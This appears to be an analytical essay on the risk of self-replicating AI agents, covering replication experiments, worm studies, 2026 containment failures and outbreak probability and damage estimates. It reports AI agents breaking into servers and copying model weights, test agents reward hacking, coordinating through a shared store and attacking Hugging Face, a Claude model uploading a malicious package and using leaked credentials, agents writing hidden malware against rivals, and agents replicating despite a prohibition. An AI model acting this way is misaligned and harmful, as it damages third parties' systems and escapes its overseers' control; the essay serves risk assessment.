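| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Qwen3.5-122B | 85 | 0 | 0% |
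| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5-122B | 36 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | its own | 47 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | its own | 25 | 0 | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | its own | 31 | 4 | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | its own | 48 | 16 | 33% |

The success rate rose from 6% to 81% between two Claude models released nine months apart. In these runs, Claude broke into computers and installed Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, rather than copying itself, because Anthropic keeps Claude's weights on its own servers. Air and colleagues offer the 81% as an estimate of the most that open-weight models will achieve as they catch up with today's leading closed models.

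In the Qwen rows, each model was copying its own weights. The last row matters most because Qwen3.6-27B did as well as GPT-5.4, even though it has only 27 billion parameters and runs on a single data-centre GPU. Of the two models with 35 billion parameters, the older one never produced a working copy and its successor did so in 13% of runs, a difference that size doesn't explain.

The percentages leave out runs in which the model refused the task. Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs and GPT-5.4 in 46 of 82. If refusals count as failures, their success rates fall to 7% and 15%. Leaving refusals out makes sense for estimating what a determined criminal could do, since he can reword the request or retrain an open-weight model until it stops refusing, but makes less sense for estimating how often a careless instruction would lead to a copy.

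The agents had more trouble installing the copy than breaking in. Qwen3.5-122B gained full control of the target in 64% of its runs, but it then found the model files needed for the copy in only about 40% of those runs. Setting up software on an unfamiliar server is ordinary technical work that AI companies are trying hard to make their models better at, so agents will probably improve at this step even if nobody trains a model to hack.

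### Chains of copies

An outbreak needs copies that make further copies. Air and colleagues tested this by taking a machine on which an agent had installed a copy and starting that copy against a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 9% of runs at this second stage and in 6% at the third. Multiplying these by the first-stage rate gives an agent with one try at each machine about a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting through all three. But an agent that can keep trying needs only about 17 attempts on average for each new copy, even at a 6% success rate.

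The researchers then ran a chain without containers, on four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They gave Qwen3.6-27B one prompt on the first machine. It broke into the second, copied itself there and passed on the prompt, and the process repeated until the fourth machine had a working copy. The whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The researchers had stored the address of the next target on each machine, so the agent didn't have to search the internet for one. A single completed chain also shows only that this can happen, not how often it would.

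Palisade's simulation of unchecked spread reached 13,000 copies in twelve hours, which is an upper bound. Starting from one copy, the population would have to double about every 53 minutes, roughly as long as each step took in the four-machine chain. It could grow that fast only if every attempt succeeded and there were always enough suitable servers.

### How much the weak targets matter

Air and colleagues describe their targets as low-difficulty, each with one vulnerability and no layers of defence. The flaws were of types common in real software, but a real company would usually have other protections behind the flawed application. The 81% success rate therefore applies to easy targets, and the experiment's results can't be used to work out the rate against hard ones.

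The size of the files is another obstacle. At two bytes per parameter, the weights of a 27-billion-parameter model take up 54 gigabytes. A company that monitors its network has a good chance of noticing when a web server that normally sends small pages receives that much data, but the test targets had no such monitoring. Without any suggestion from the researchers, a few of the agents avoided sending the file themselves by downloading the weights from Hugging Face, a public repository of open-weight models. Many companies legitimately download models from there, so the traffic would look less suspicious, though it would be just as large.

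Hardware is probably the tightest limit. Even the smaller models in the experiment ran on a GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory, and Qwen3.5-122B used two. Few of the world's badly protected web servers have such a GPU, and an agent that breaks into a machine without a suitable one cannot run its model there.

Some critics object more to how people interpret the experiment. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Antoine Casanova-Mazet, head of innovation at a business school, calls the system "more a worm with a planner attached". That is a fair description, and it helps correct the impression of a mind escaping onto the internet. But owners of vulnerable servers still have reason to worry, because planning lets the worm exploit flaws that its maker didn't know about.

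### A worm loose on a network of 33 machines

A month later, Guan and colleagues at the University of Toronto, the Vector Institute, the University of Cambridge and the company ServiceNow gave their worm a harder task. Palisade's agent had faced one target at a time, but the worm had to find its own way through an isolated network of 33 machines, including Linux servers, Windows computers and small connected devices. The researchers had planted common vulnerabilities of the kind found in company networks. They ran the experiment 15 times, for seven days each, without intervening.

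On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 vulnerabilities, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the 33-machine network. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average and seven at most. The paper also says that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but this looks like a mistake, because 23.1 is 73.8% of the 31.3 vulnerabilities found and only 70% of the 33 machines.

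The result is surprising because the worm used a model small enough for a single GPU, and researchers had previously judged such models too weak to be a serious threat. Guan and colleagues list the usual failings of small models: repeating failed attacks, losing track of passwords they found earlier, and writing faulty code. They suspect that the main problem is missing knowledge and that the models' decisions are good enough. A small model may correctly identify a server's flaw but fail because it lacks the exact details needed to exploit it. The researchers' scaffold supplied the missing information when the model needed it.

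A model's score in a replication test may depend heavily on its scaffold, the software built around it, so a poor score may only mean that nobody has built a good scaffold yet. That would make RepliBench's finding that no model was a credible threat in 2025 less reassuring, because anyone can download an open-weight model from that period and build better software for it, and nobody can withdraw the model.

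The worm also avoids part of the hardware problem by sending queries from small devices to captured GPU machines. The network still had to contain some GPUs, and if a defender found and cleaned those machines, the remaining copies would have no model to call.

The worm reached 62% of a network that, like Palisade's targets, had been deliberately made vulnerable. An ordinary company's network might have fewer openings or more, so the worm's reach there could differ. In such tests, a model may also have seen the flaws, and ways of exploiting them, during training. Guan and colleagues partly addressed this objection by including three vulnerabilities from 2026, which the worm could know about only from security advisories.

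The experiment is less informative about detection. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide or erase traces of its activity, because they didn't want to build something useful to criminals. A company with good monitoring might therefore have caught this worm early, but a criminal would presumably build one that was better hidden. The researchers suggest further work on better detection and stronger isolation between machines.

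The result also comes from a single team, and other scientists can't easily check it yet. The paper was still under peer review when it appeared, and the researchers withheld the worm's code and parts of its design. They plan to publish the test network and let vetted researchers apply for access to the worm, which is a sensible way to handle dangerous software.

### Anthropic's experiments with household devices

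Data-centre GPUs are far less numerous than cheap connected gadgets, and their owners tend to look after them. On 12 October 2026, Zhou and Freeman published experiments on whether replicating agents could use the gadgets instead. News reports often combined the results, although the experiments addressed separate questions and the strongest results came from different models.

To test whether unbranded Android TV boxes can run a useful model, researchers connected 15 of them and ran one of Google's Gemma models. Each box had only 1 to 4 gigabytes of memory, so the researchers had to divide the 26-billion-parameter model among all 15, according to Volny.centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence jako domácí virus*, a Czech news report. The model ran, but at only 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic Issues Warning Over Self-Replicating AI* (2026),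 a sceptical blog post. At that rate, a 300-word message takes about 17 minutes.

Another experiment tested whether a small model, Qwen3.5-9B (9 billion parameters), could get a language model running on a device it had never encountered. It succeeded on 8 of 9 types of hardware. *Anthropic предупреждает* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, reports that the model it installed was Llama 3.1-8B, so the experiment tested installation skill rather than self-replication.

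The small model also did better when each generation left notes for the next about what had worked and what had failed. It succeeded in setting up inference 45% of the time in the first generation and between 61% and 84% of the time in later ones, according to Volny.centrum.cz. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* reports that the 84% came in the fifth generation. The model's weights did not change, so the improvement came entirely from the notes. A test of a first-generation agent may therefore underestimate what its descendants could do, at least on similar devices.

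To complete the full cycle, an agent had to scan a network, get onto a new device, install a model there and continue from that device. Among the open-weight models tested, only GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, completed it. It reached all eight test devices in four of five trials. With so few trials, that result is statistically consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 30% to nearly 100%. Models with 30 billion parameters or fewer could do many of the individual steps but made mistakes when combining them.

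### Whether GLM-5.2 replicated itself

GLM-5.2 is far too large to run on a TV box. Freedom Bunker points out that it ran on a separate server throughout and installed a small Llama model on each device. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) records the resulting objection that a test doesn't show self-replication if the controlling model runs elsewhere.

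Critics correctly point out that GLM-5.2 did not put a copy of itself on any of the eight devices, and that anyone who switched off its server would have stopped the spread. Anthropic established that a sufficiently capable model can carry out the whole sequence of tasks on this kind of device. To be a weight replicator, a model would need the same skill and would also have to be small enough for the devices to run.

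The devices, which were software imitations of Android devices, were also easier to enter than most because each had an open port that let anyone connect without logging in. Anthropic calls the result an "upper bound on real-world success". According to iXBT, the researchers deliberately left out the work of breaking in because earlier studies had already shown that small models can exploit vulnerabilities. That is a reasonable way to study installation on its own. But an agent has to break in before it can install anything, so its success rate for the whole task can't be higher than its rate for the harder step.

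But some real devices are just as open. In early 2026, according to Volny.centrum.cz, researchers at the security company Synthient documented a botnet called Kimwolf that took over similar TV boxes, some of which had shipped with this port open. Standard Android keeps the port closed until the owner turns it on and approves the connection. The test conditions were therefore realistic for the least secure products on the market, but not for most others.

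Anthropic sells access to closed models and competes with companies that release open-weight ones. Freedom Bunker suspects that Anthropic's study is meant to build a case for restricting open-weight releases. This commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how Anthropic frames its results, but the main technical claims don't depend on trusting the company. Palisade had already published a test in which a 27-billion-parameter model copied its own weights from end to end, which is a stronger result in one respect, though the model ran on servers with data-centre GPUs. No one has yet shown a model of that size or smaller doing the same on household devices.

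Hardware would limit such a replicator even if the model were good enough. Setting up inference took the smaller model in Anthropic's study 28 to 51 hours and the larger one 71 to 150 hours, according to Volny.centrum.cz. The same report says Anthropic estimates that a network the size of Kimwolf could hold about 133,000 copies of a model, with a combined computing power of at most 40 high-end GPUs. Kimwolf infected about 2 million devices, or around 15 for each copy. A copy split across 15 devices in different homes would have to keep running when owners unplugged some of them.

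### The forecast for the end of 2026

Zhou and Freeman expect that if small models keep improving at their historical rate, they will match GLM-5.2's capability by the end of 2026, and that small weight replicators may be possible soon after. The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres* goes further, reporting that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of the year, but matching GLM-5.2 would only mean completing the simplified test, with its open ports and imitation devices. Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns* is more careful and says not to expect broad autonomous spread in the coming months.

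The forecast is an extrapolation, so it could fail if small models improve more slowly than before. It could also come true but have little practical effect, if the slow hardware matters more than the model's skill. A clear test would be whether a model with 30 billion parameters or fewer can complete the full cycle on the same eight devices.

An evaluation from late October 2026 is relevant to the general trend, but not to small models. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, on 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. The model refused none of them and completed three at least once, Irregular's best recorded result for an open-weight model. In those three, it worked across several machines and repaired its own tools when they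 failed, which a replicating agent also has to do. Irregular had seen the same progress in closed models, starting with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, so open-weight models appear to be less than a year behind on this kind of task.

Irregular also examined how GLM-5.3 found flaws that the testers had inserted into open-source programs. Code that the model had memorized in training played a part in about 80% of the successful runs examined. In some runs it provided an early clue, and in others it only confirmed what the model had already found. A model that has memorized the original program can spot what has changed, so such tests may overstate its ability to find flaws in software it has never seen. The same memory also helps an attacker when the target runs well-known software, as a great many machines do.

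## How far can the probability of an outbreak be estimated?

Present evidence can't narrow the yearly probability of an outbreak much, so estimates from well below 0.1% to tens of percent are all defensible. There are no documented outbreaks of replicating agents from which to calculate a rate, and success rates from laboratory tests don't measure how likely an outbreak is.

### Why there is no record to count from

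An insurer can estimate the chance of a house fire by counting past fires. There are no past outbreaks to count, so the record can give only a very loose upper limit on the probability of one. If that probability were the same every year, it would take about 360 consecutive years without an outbreak to be 95% confident that it was below 0.83%, the break-even figure in the invented monitoring example.

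The absence of an outbreak in 2024 is poor evidence about 2027, because models in 2024 couldn't yet carry out every step of self-replication. One more year without an outbreak would also be weak evidence, since an annual probability of 1% implies a 99% chance of no outbreak that year, and a probability of 20% still implies an 80% chance.

Small outbreaks might also go unnoticed. After Anthropic's models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, the company reached two of them, and Axios reports that neither had detected the intrusion. Ordinary technical failures can also be mistaken for outbreaks. When failures hit Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and American air traffic in November 2026, the US Homeland Security Secretary passed on a contact's theory that superintelligence was responsible, while saying he was 98% certain that they weren't cyberattacks. According to IBTimes UK's *Rogue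 AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears*, investigators attributed the failures to a router installation, a software bug and a shortage of network capacity.

Counting near misses doesn't help much, because it is unclear what to divide by. Anthropic found four incidents in roughly 481 million transcripts, or one in 120 million, but in most of those transcripts the model had no internet connection and no instruction to attack anything. Anthropic had first searched about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests in which it thought Claude might have had internet access, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. Neither figure is a rate of outbreaks, and the second is about 2,500 times the first.

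### Why success in a test is not a probability of an outbreak

In Palisade's experiment, Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded 81% of the time when told to install a model on a weakly protected machine with the right hardware and no defenders. The probability of an outbreak also depends on how often anyone starts such an attempt, how common such machines are, and how long the copies last. If owners remove every copy within an hour, there could be almost no chance of an outbreak even at an 81% success rate. A 6% rate could be enough for one if thousands of copies can keep trying.

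In RepliBench, the models that Black and colleagues tested were good at navigating hosting providers' websites but much worse at installing copies and keeping access to them. Albeu's *Mungesa e qasjes së qëndrueshme në serverë*, an Albanian summary of a TechCrunch report, says models also had trouble with identity checks. It treats staying active on the open internet as a separate challenge from copying.

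At least until recently, there was also no general estimate to draw on for the risk of AI systems escaping control. In late 2025, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was still aiming to produce the first comprehensive assessments of that risk across the industry, according to its *Progress Report* (2025).

### Multiplying the steps

A common way to estimate the probability of something that has never happened is to break it into steps. For an outbreak, these could be:

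- An agent that can replicate starts running with no human in control of it.
- It obtains computing power by renting, stealing or capturing machines.
- It sets up working copies there.
- The copies multiply faster than people remove them.
- The population survives a deliberate effort to shut it down.

Harm doesn't belong on this list because L already averages over the damage outbreaks do. Including harm in p would count it twice.

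The probability of an outbreak is the product of the five probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. The figures below are invented, and give every step the same probability:

| Probability of each step | Probability of all five |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.03% |
| 35% | 0.5% |
| 45% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3% |
| 80% | 33% |

Small differences in the probability of each step become large differences in the product. Hardly anyone could defend 45% over 35% as the chance that a population of agents survives a shutdown effort, yet using 35% for every step gives a product below the invented break-even figure of 0.83%, and using 45% gives one above it.

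The estimate also depends on the number of steps. Someone who split each of the five steps into two and again gave every step 50% would get 0.1% instead of 3%, without having learned anything about agents. In principle the smaller steps should get higher probabilities, but it's easy to forget this when 50% only means "no idea".

### What the product leaves out

The steps are related, and the usual mistake is to ignore this. An agent that is good enough to get hold of servers is probably also good enough to install software on them. Suppose there is an even chance that agents are competent, with a 90% chance of success at every step, or incompetent, with a 10% chance at every step. Each step then has a 50% chance on average, and multiplying the five averages gives about 3%. The actual probability of completing all five is about 30%, because nearly all of it comes from the case in which agents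 are competent. Success at one step can also make another less likely. An agent that copies itself very fast creates a lot of visible activity, which makes it easier to find and remove.

An outbreak could also happen by more than one route. A scaffold replicator might rent servers, and a worm might capture them. According to Albeu, Matthew Gray of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI-safety organisation, told TechCrunch that unauthorised replication may be more likely inside an AI company because the servers and software for running powerful models are already there. If three independent routes each had a 3% chance of leading to an outbreak, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9%.

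A chain of steps describes one attempt, and there could be many in a year. Twenty independent attempts, each with a 3% chance of causing an outbreak, would have a 46% chance of causing at least one. Assuming independence can badly overstate the risk, because attempts often fail for a common reason. If no available model can keep its copies running for a month, all twenty attempts will fail.

Finally, a person can carry out some of the steps. Deliberately releasing an agent makes the loss of control certain, which raises the invented 3% to 6%. Also paying for its first servers raises it to 12.5%. People have already tried something close to this. A report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, mentions Conway, a platform launched in February 2026 whose developers claimed to have made an AI that could support itself financially, reproduce and evolve without human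 help. Digi24's *Agenții AI care scapă de sub control*, a Romanian news article on the report, adds that the report's author, Ben Hayum, considers the agents of that time limited but thinks they have advanced considerably since.

A model's refusals are unlikely to stop such a person. Chris Canal, who runs the AI testing company EquiStamp, told Engadget that "basically any strategy you Google for removing safeguards from a model works." Experts quoted by Live Science worry more about criminals using agents than about agents getting out of control on their own. That seems right for the near future, since a criminal doesn't need an agent that tends to copy itself.

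### Do agents replicate without being told to?

In *Dive into the Agent Matrix*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tried to measure that tendency separately from capability. They put agents in charge of an online service running on Kubernetes, a widely used system for managing software across a group of machines. In one scenario the agent had to keep response times below 50 milliseconds while the number of requests rose and fell. The instructions didn't mention replication, but the agent could add copies of its own service with a single command.

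The researchers ran each model ten times and recorded how often it made more copies than the task required. These are some of the results:

| Model | Runs in which it replicated | Runs with more copies than needed | Copies made in all ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 0% | 20 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 10% | 20 |
| o4-mini | 90% | 60% | 32 |
| Qwen3-32B, reasoning first | 100% | 80% | 38 |
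| Qwen3-32B, without reasoning | 100% | 100% | 44 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 66 |

Zhang and colleagues found that more than half of the 21 models they tested had a pronounced tendency towards uncontrolled replication under pressure. But a high capability score doesn't by itself imply a high risk of unprompted copying. A capability test would have given Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen2.5-72B the same perfect score, although Qwen made more than three times as many copies.

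"Uncontrolled" is a strong word for this behaviour, though. The agents' job was to add capacity when the service slowed down, and they did so with the standard command, on machines their owner had provided. Making seven copies where two would do wastes money, but it is very different from setting up a copy on somebody else's server and keeping it there.

In one variation, the instructions forbade the agent to use the group's resources. Claude 3.7 Sonnet stopped replicating, and o4-mini's rate fell from 90% to 20%. But Claude Sonnet 4, which had never made an unnecessary copy, still replicated in every run, and Qwen3-32B without reasoning replicated in 90% of runs. The agent also had to keep the service fast, which conflicted with the prohibition, and these two models mostly put the task first.

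With ten runs per model, a score of 0% is statistically consistent with a true rate of up to about 31%. Much lower rates could also matter. If agents did ten million tasks a day and made an unauthorised copy in one task out of a million, they would make ten copies a day. Researchers could not distinguish a one-in-a-million rate from zero with so few runs.

In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents wrote self-copying code that nobody had asked for. SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes how researchers told three instances of one Claude model to rewrite the same shared program, each in a different programming language. Nobody told the agents about one another. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* reports that within four hours they had made self-replicating malware to attack their rivals,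 and that they also shut down one another's processes and tried to hide the malicious code. The agents did not copy themselves, but agents that will write a self-copying program to finish a translation job might copy themselves if that looked useful.

### The break-ins of 2026

The incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which happened in different ways, are the best evidence of how agents behave when a test goes wrong on the real internet.

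Qubit's *A bíró, aki ott sem volt* (2026), a Hungarian reconstruction of the OpenAI case, draws mainly on an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, another AI-safety organisation. OpenAI had put each agent in its own isolated environment and told it to find a planted flaw and submit a secret string, the "flag", as proof. Between 30% and 40% of the tasks were faulty, and some of these were impossible. The models had learned in training never to give up, and they were rewarded only for submitting the flag.

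In May a stuck agent found that all the environments used the same internal software store, and left a question there for the other agents. Agents in other environments answered. By late June they had administrator access to the store. An alarm went off on 27 June, but the engineers on duty traced the traffic to the tests and let them continue. In July the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and 688 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, the model repository. IBTimes UK reports that they ran code on dozens of its servers. OpenAI noticed unusual activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face made the attack public.

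The agents seem to have acted more to get a good score than to survive. OpenAI describes much of the behaviour as *reward hacking*, which means getting the score in a way the designers didn't intend. War on the Rocks' *Humanity's Promethean Gap with AI* reports that some agents set hidden tripwires to learn how the grading worked, knowing that this could end their own runs, and that others refused to join what one called "clearly infrastructure hacking". Agents that accept termination to help the group's score are poor evidence of a drive for self-preservation. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* gives a simpler explanation for why agents grab computing power, which is that developers reward models in training for solving problems by whatever means they can find.

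Unprompted replication is still possible under this explanation, which also suggests when to expect it. Hayum lists three ways an agent could come to maintain itself indefinitely. Someone could tell it to survive, it could receive a task so long or difficult that it never ends, or it could conclude that continuing to exist is the best way to finish its task.

A faulty set-up had left the internet connection open, so Claude did not have to break out. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 planned to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public store of Python software. It needed an email address to do this, and a phone number to register the address. It tried to pay for the number with credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency, but neither worked. It then found a free email provider that PyPI hadn't blocked. Fifteen systems installed the package, and Claude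 used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. The episode is evidence about the step of obtaining resources, because the agent failed to get any money but found a way to do without it.

Anthropic at first said that its models appeared to have attacked real systems because they mistook them for part of a simulation, but it later withdrew that explanation as too generous. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript with stronger hints that the targets were real, it usually continued and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An internal research model did stop when it realised it was not in a simulation, but it continued in most reruns. Newer models do better but are still not reliable. In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos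 5.1.

These cases are strong evidence that containment can fail. Two leading companies wrongly believed they had isolated their agents, one because the agents found a shared system and the other because of a configuration mistake. OpenAI's staff also saw a warning and misjudged it. These failures are a good reason to raise any very low estimate of the probability of loss of control, the first step in the chain.

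These incidents are much weaker evidence about replication. Each of Anthropic's incidents involved a single instance of Claude, which pursued the exercise it had been given and never coordinated with other agents. Mythos 5 had its code running on 15 outside systems but didn't set up another copy of itself on any of them. OpenAI itself had started the hundreds of agents running there. Albeu notes that engineers have so far been able to limit the damage by switching the models off, but this works only while the models run on the company's own machines. Hayum calls the agents of that summer "persistent" and reserves the term "sovereign agents" for ones that could obtain computing power, replicate across networks and resist shutdown.

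### What people have estimated

Most public statements about the likelihood of replicating agents answer a different question from the one the break-even rule asks.

Some forecasts concern what AI agents will be capable of. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that in 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's, but more capable, might be able to take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet. In October Zhou and Freeman expected that small weight replicators might be possible soon after the end of the year. Neither forecast includes a probability that such a system gets loose and survives.

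Others predict that replicators will appear, but that could happen without an outbreak. One reader of eggsyntax's essay gave even odds of seeing scaffold replicators by the end of 2026. Anthropic expects "a future awash with agents", some outside human control, but gives no date for this. The Indian Express' *AI could 'self-replicate' and hijack internet, warns Anthropic* quotes the company as saying that the prediction goes beyond its experiments. In late October Canal told Engadget that he would have named the summer of 2027 as the time to be really worried, and that Anthropic, which expects trouble sooner, may know things he doesn't. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, also thinks self-replicating models will come, but calls their form and consequences "a completely open question".

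eggsyntax gave the figure closest to what a decision-maker needs, in a reply to a reader: below 20% for serious harm from scaffold replicators in 2026, leaving out scams that people start. It is an upper limit, so it fits a belief in 15% as well as a belief in 0.5%. It also leaves out weight replicators and some of the harm that people might cause deliberately. And eggsyntax added that the estimate had been changing rapidly over the previous month.

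Others decline to give a number. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said in October that nobody yet knows the likelihood of AI models spreading autonomously, and that "it's not zero, but nor is it guaranteed" (Geo News, 2026). The same article quotes Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, who found "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration" in Anthropic's study. Martin's denial that the experiments amount to a security crisis is compatible with a yearly outbreak probability of 1%, or even 5%.

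### Which side of 0.83%?

Reasonable estimates fall well above and well below the invented break-even figure. A sceptic who gives each of the five steps a 20% chance gets 0.03% a year, and a worried observer who gives each step an 80% chance gets 33%. The tests and incidents don't rule out either estimate.

The evidence weakens some parts of the sceptic's case more than others. The break-ins of 2026 make it hard to argue that agents will stay contained, and the replication tests make it hard to argue that they can't install copies. If someone released them deliberately, their own inclinations wouldn't matter. Anyone whose estimate is far below 0.83% therefore has to argue mainly that the copies will run short of money or suitable hardware, or that people will remove them faster than they multiply. That may well be true, but researchers have tested these later steps least.

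Someone who averages the two views can also easily cross a low threshold. Anyone who gives the worried observer's 33% more than about a one-in-40 chance of being right, and otherwise agrees with the sceptic, ends up above the break-even figure of 0.83%. If the monitoring removed only 3% of the expected loss instead of 30%, the break-even figure would be 8.3%, and the worried observer would need about a one-in-four chance of being right.

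## How large could the harm be, and how fast would it grow?

Damage from past computer worms and botnets has ranged from almost nothing to about $10 billion, and an outbreak that nobody could end might cost far more. Replicating agents haven't caused an outbreak yet, so estimates of L, the loss from one, have to start from these cases.

### What past outbreaks cost

Computer scientists have measured how far some of these programs spread. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) counted the addresses that Slammer infected, and *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues) followed Mirai for seven months. Damage totals are scarcer. The US General Accounting Office estimated the damage from the Morris worm, Britain's health department estimated WannaCry's cost to the health service, and the White House estimated the damage from NotPetya. The Emotet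 figures come from US federal agencies.

| Outbreak | Machines infected | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Morris worm, 1988 | About 6,000 | $100,000 to $10 million |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 | No official total |
| Conficker, 2008 | Several million | No official total |
| Mirai, 2016 | 600,000 at its peak | No official total |
| WannaCry, 2017 | More than 200,000 | £92 million for the health service in England alone |
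| NotPetya, 2017 | About 49,000 at one company, Maersk | $10 billion |
| Emotet, until 2021 | 1.6 million in the ten months before its takedown | Up to $1 million per incident for US local governments |

The number of infected machines is a poor guide to the damage. Conficker's operators did little with their millions of machines beyond sending spam and selling fake antivirus software. NotPetya reached far fewer machines, but it made their data unrecoverable. Slammer carried no destructive code, yet its traffic overloaded networks so badly that airlines cancelled flights, cash machines failed and an emergency call centre near Seattle lost its data-entry terminals. Moore and colleagues thought a malicious version would probably have done much more harm.

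The damage figures are also shaky. The General Accounting Office's highest estimate of the Morris worm's damage is a hundred times its lowest. Even the count of 6,000 infected machines was a guess. Paul Graham, a friend of the worm's author, recalls that someone supposed the internet had 60,000 computers and that the worm had reached a tenth of them. The White House never published how it calculated its $10 billion estimate for NotPetya, and three of the best-known victims, Merck, FedEx and Maersk, together reported only about $1.5 billion in losses. In 2004 the Congressional Research Service found that security firms' estimates of worldwide losses in 2003 ranged from $13 billion, for worms and viruses, to $226 billion, for all overt attacks, and that the firms' methods were basically anecdotal.

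Damage estimates can be too high or too low. Firms that sell security benefit from high figures, but many victims never report a loss, and households don't bill anyone for the time they spend resetting a router. Engadget reports that Sony estimated it lost about $2.7 million in revenue because of Mirai, but that figure leaves out every other company that went offline the same day. Most of those companies were bystanders. Antonakakis and colleagues think the attacker was targeting gaming services and disrupted the wider internet by accident.

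These figures are precise enough to distinguish a $100 million outbreak from a $10 billion one, but not a $10 billion outbreak from a $20 billion one. The hypothetical monitoring example assumes a $20 billion loss, about twice the damage of the costliest case on record.

### How delay multiplies an outbreak

If a population doubles every d days, then after t days it is 2^(t/d) times its original size. If it doubles every three days, a 30-day delay allows ten doublings and multiplies the population by 1,024. If it doubles every seven days, the same delay multiplies it by about 20.

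A weight replicator on household devices could plausibly double its number of copies in several days. Zhou and Freeman expect such a worm to take days to copy itself, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Devices*. They call their estimate of its spread rough because it rests on one type of device and one past botnet.

Ordinary worms have spread far faster. Antonakakis and colleagues put Mirai's initial doubling time at 75 minutes, compared with 37 minutes for Code Red in 2001 and 9 minutes for Blaster in 2003. Slammer doubled every 8.5 seconds, according to *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003), and infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, before anyone could react.

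People have time to respond to a worm that doubles once a week, but only if they know about it. A slow worm produces less unusual traffic, so it may take longer to notice. If two worms start at the same size, and defenders take nine days to notice the one that doubles every three days but ten weeks to notice the one that doubles every week, the slower worm will be 128 times as large as the faster one when they start work on it.

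### What limits growth

No population keeps doubling for long, because vulnerable machines run out. Suppose K machines are vulnerable and N of them are already infected. A worm that picks targets at random wastes a fraction N/K of its otherwise successful attacks on machines it already has. Its growth per day is then

g × N × (1 − N/K)

where g is the growth rate at the very start. The population rises almost exponentially at first, grows at half its original rate when half the machines are infected, and levels off at K. Moore and colleagues found that this *logistic* curve fitted Slammer's early spread extremely well.

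The next table shows an invented outbreak that starts with 100 infected machines. It can reach at most 2 million machines, roughly the number of devices in the Kimwolf botnet.

| Days of delay | Doubling every 3 days, no limit | Doubling every 3 days, limit of 2 million | Doubling every 7 days, no limit | Doubling every 7 days, limit of 2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 102,400 | 97,000 | 1,950 | 1,950 |
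| 60 | 105 million | 1.96 million | 38,000 | 37,000 |
| 90 | 107 billion | 2 million | 742,000 | 541,000 |

With the three-day doubling time, the first month of delay multiplies the outbreak by nearly a thousand. The third month adds only 2%, because by then the worm has infected almost every machine it can.

Real worms often slow down sooner. Mirai infected 11,000 devices in its first ten minutes and 64,500 in its first 20 hours. If it had kept doubling every 75 minutes, it would have passed 600 million by then. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that it fell short because the devices were too slow, guessing passwords was inefficient, or the separate program that installed the malware couldn't keep up. Slammer slowed after about three minutes because its copies were competing for the same network capacity.

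Patches lower the number of devices a worm can infect. Mirai held steady at 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016 and reached 600,000 at the end of November, when a new version exploited a flaw in home routers. Deutsche Telekom soon patched its customers' routers, and by late February only about 100,000 infected devices remained. An AI worm that can read security advisories and switch to another flaw would lose fewer devices to any one patch.

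A copy also has to last long enough to make more copies. Anthropic's forecast depends on this condition. The Korea Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate across smart-home devices, Anthropic warns* (2026) reports that a slow network could keep growing if each compromised device infected enough others. If each copy makes an average of m new copies before someone removes it, the population grows when m is above 1 and shrinks when m is below 1.

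Suppose a copy makes another every five days and survives for ten days, so each copy makes two more and m is 2. If owners and internet providers halve its lifetime, m falls to 1 and growth stops. Halving the lifetime of a worm with an m of 20 would only reduce m to 10, and the worm would keep spreading almost as before. The fraction of expected loss that a measure removes, r, can therefore be very high against a slow replicator and close to zero against a fast one.

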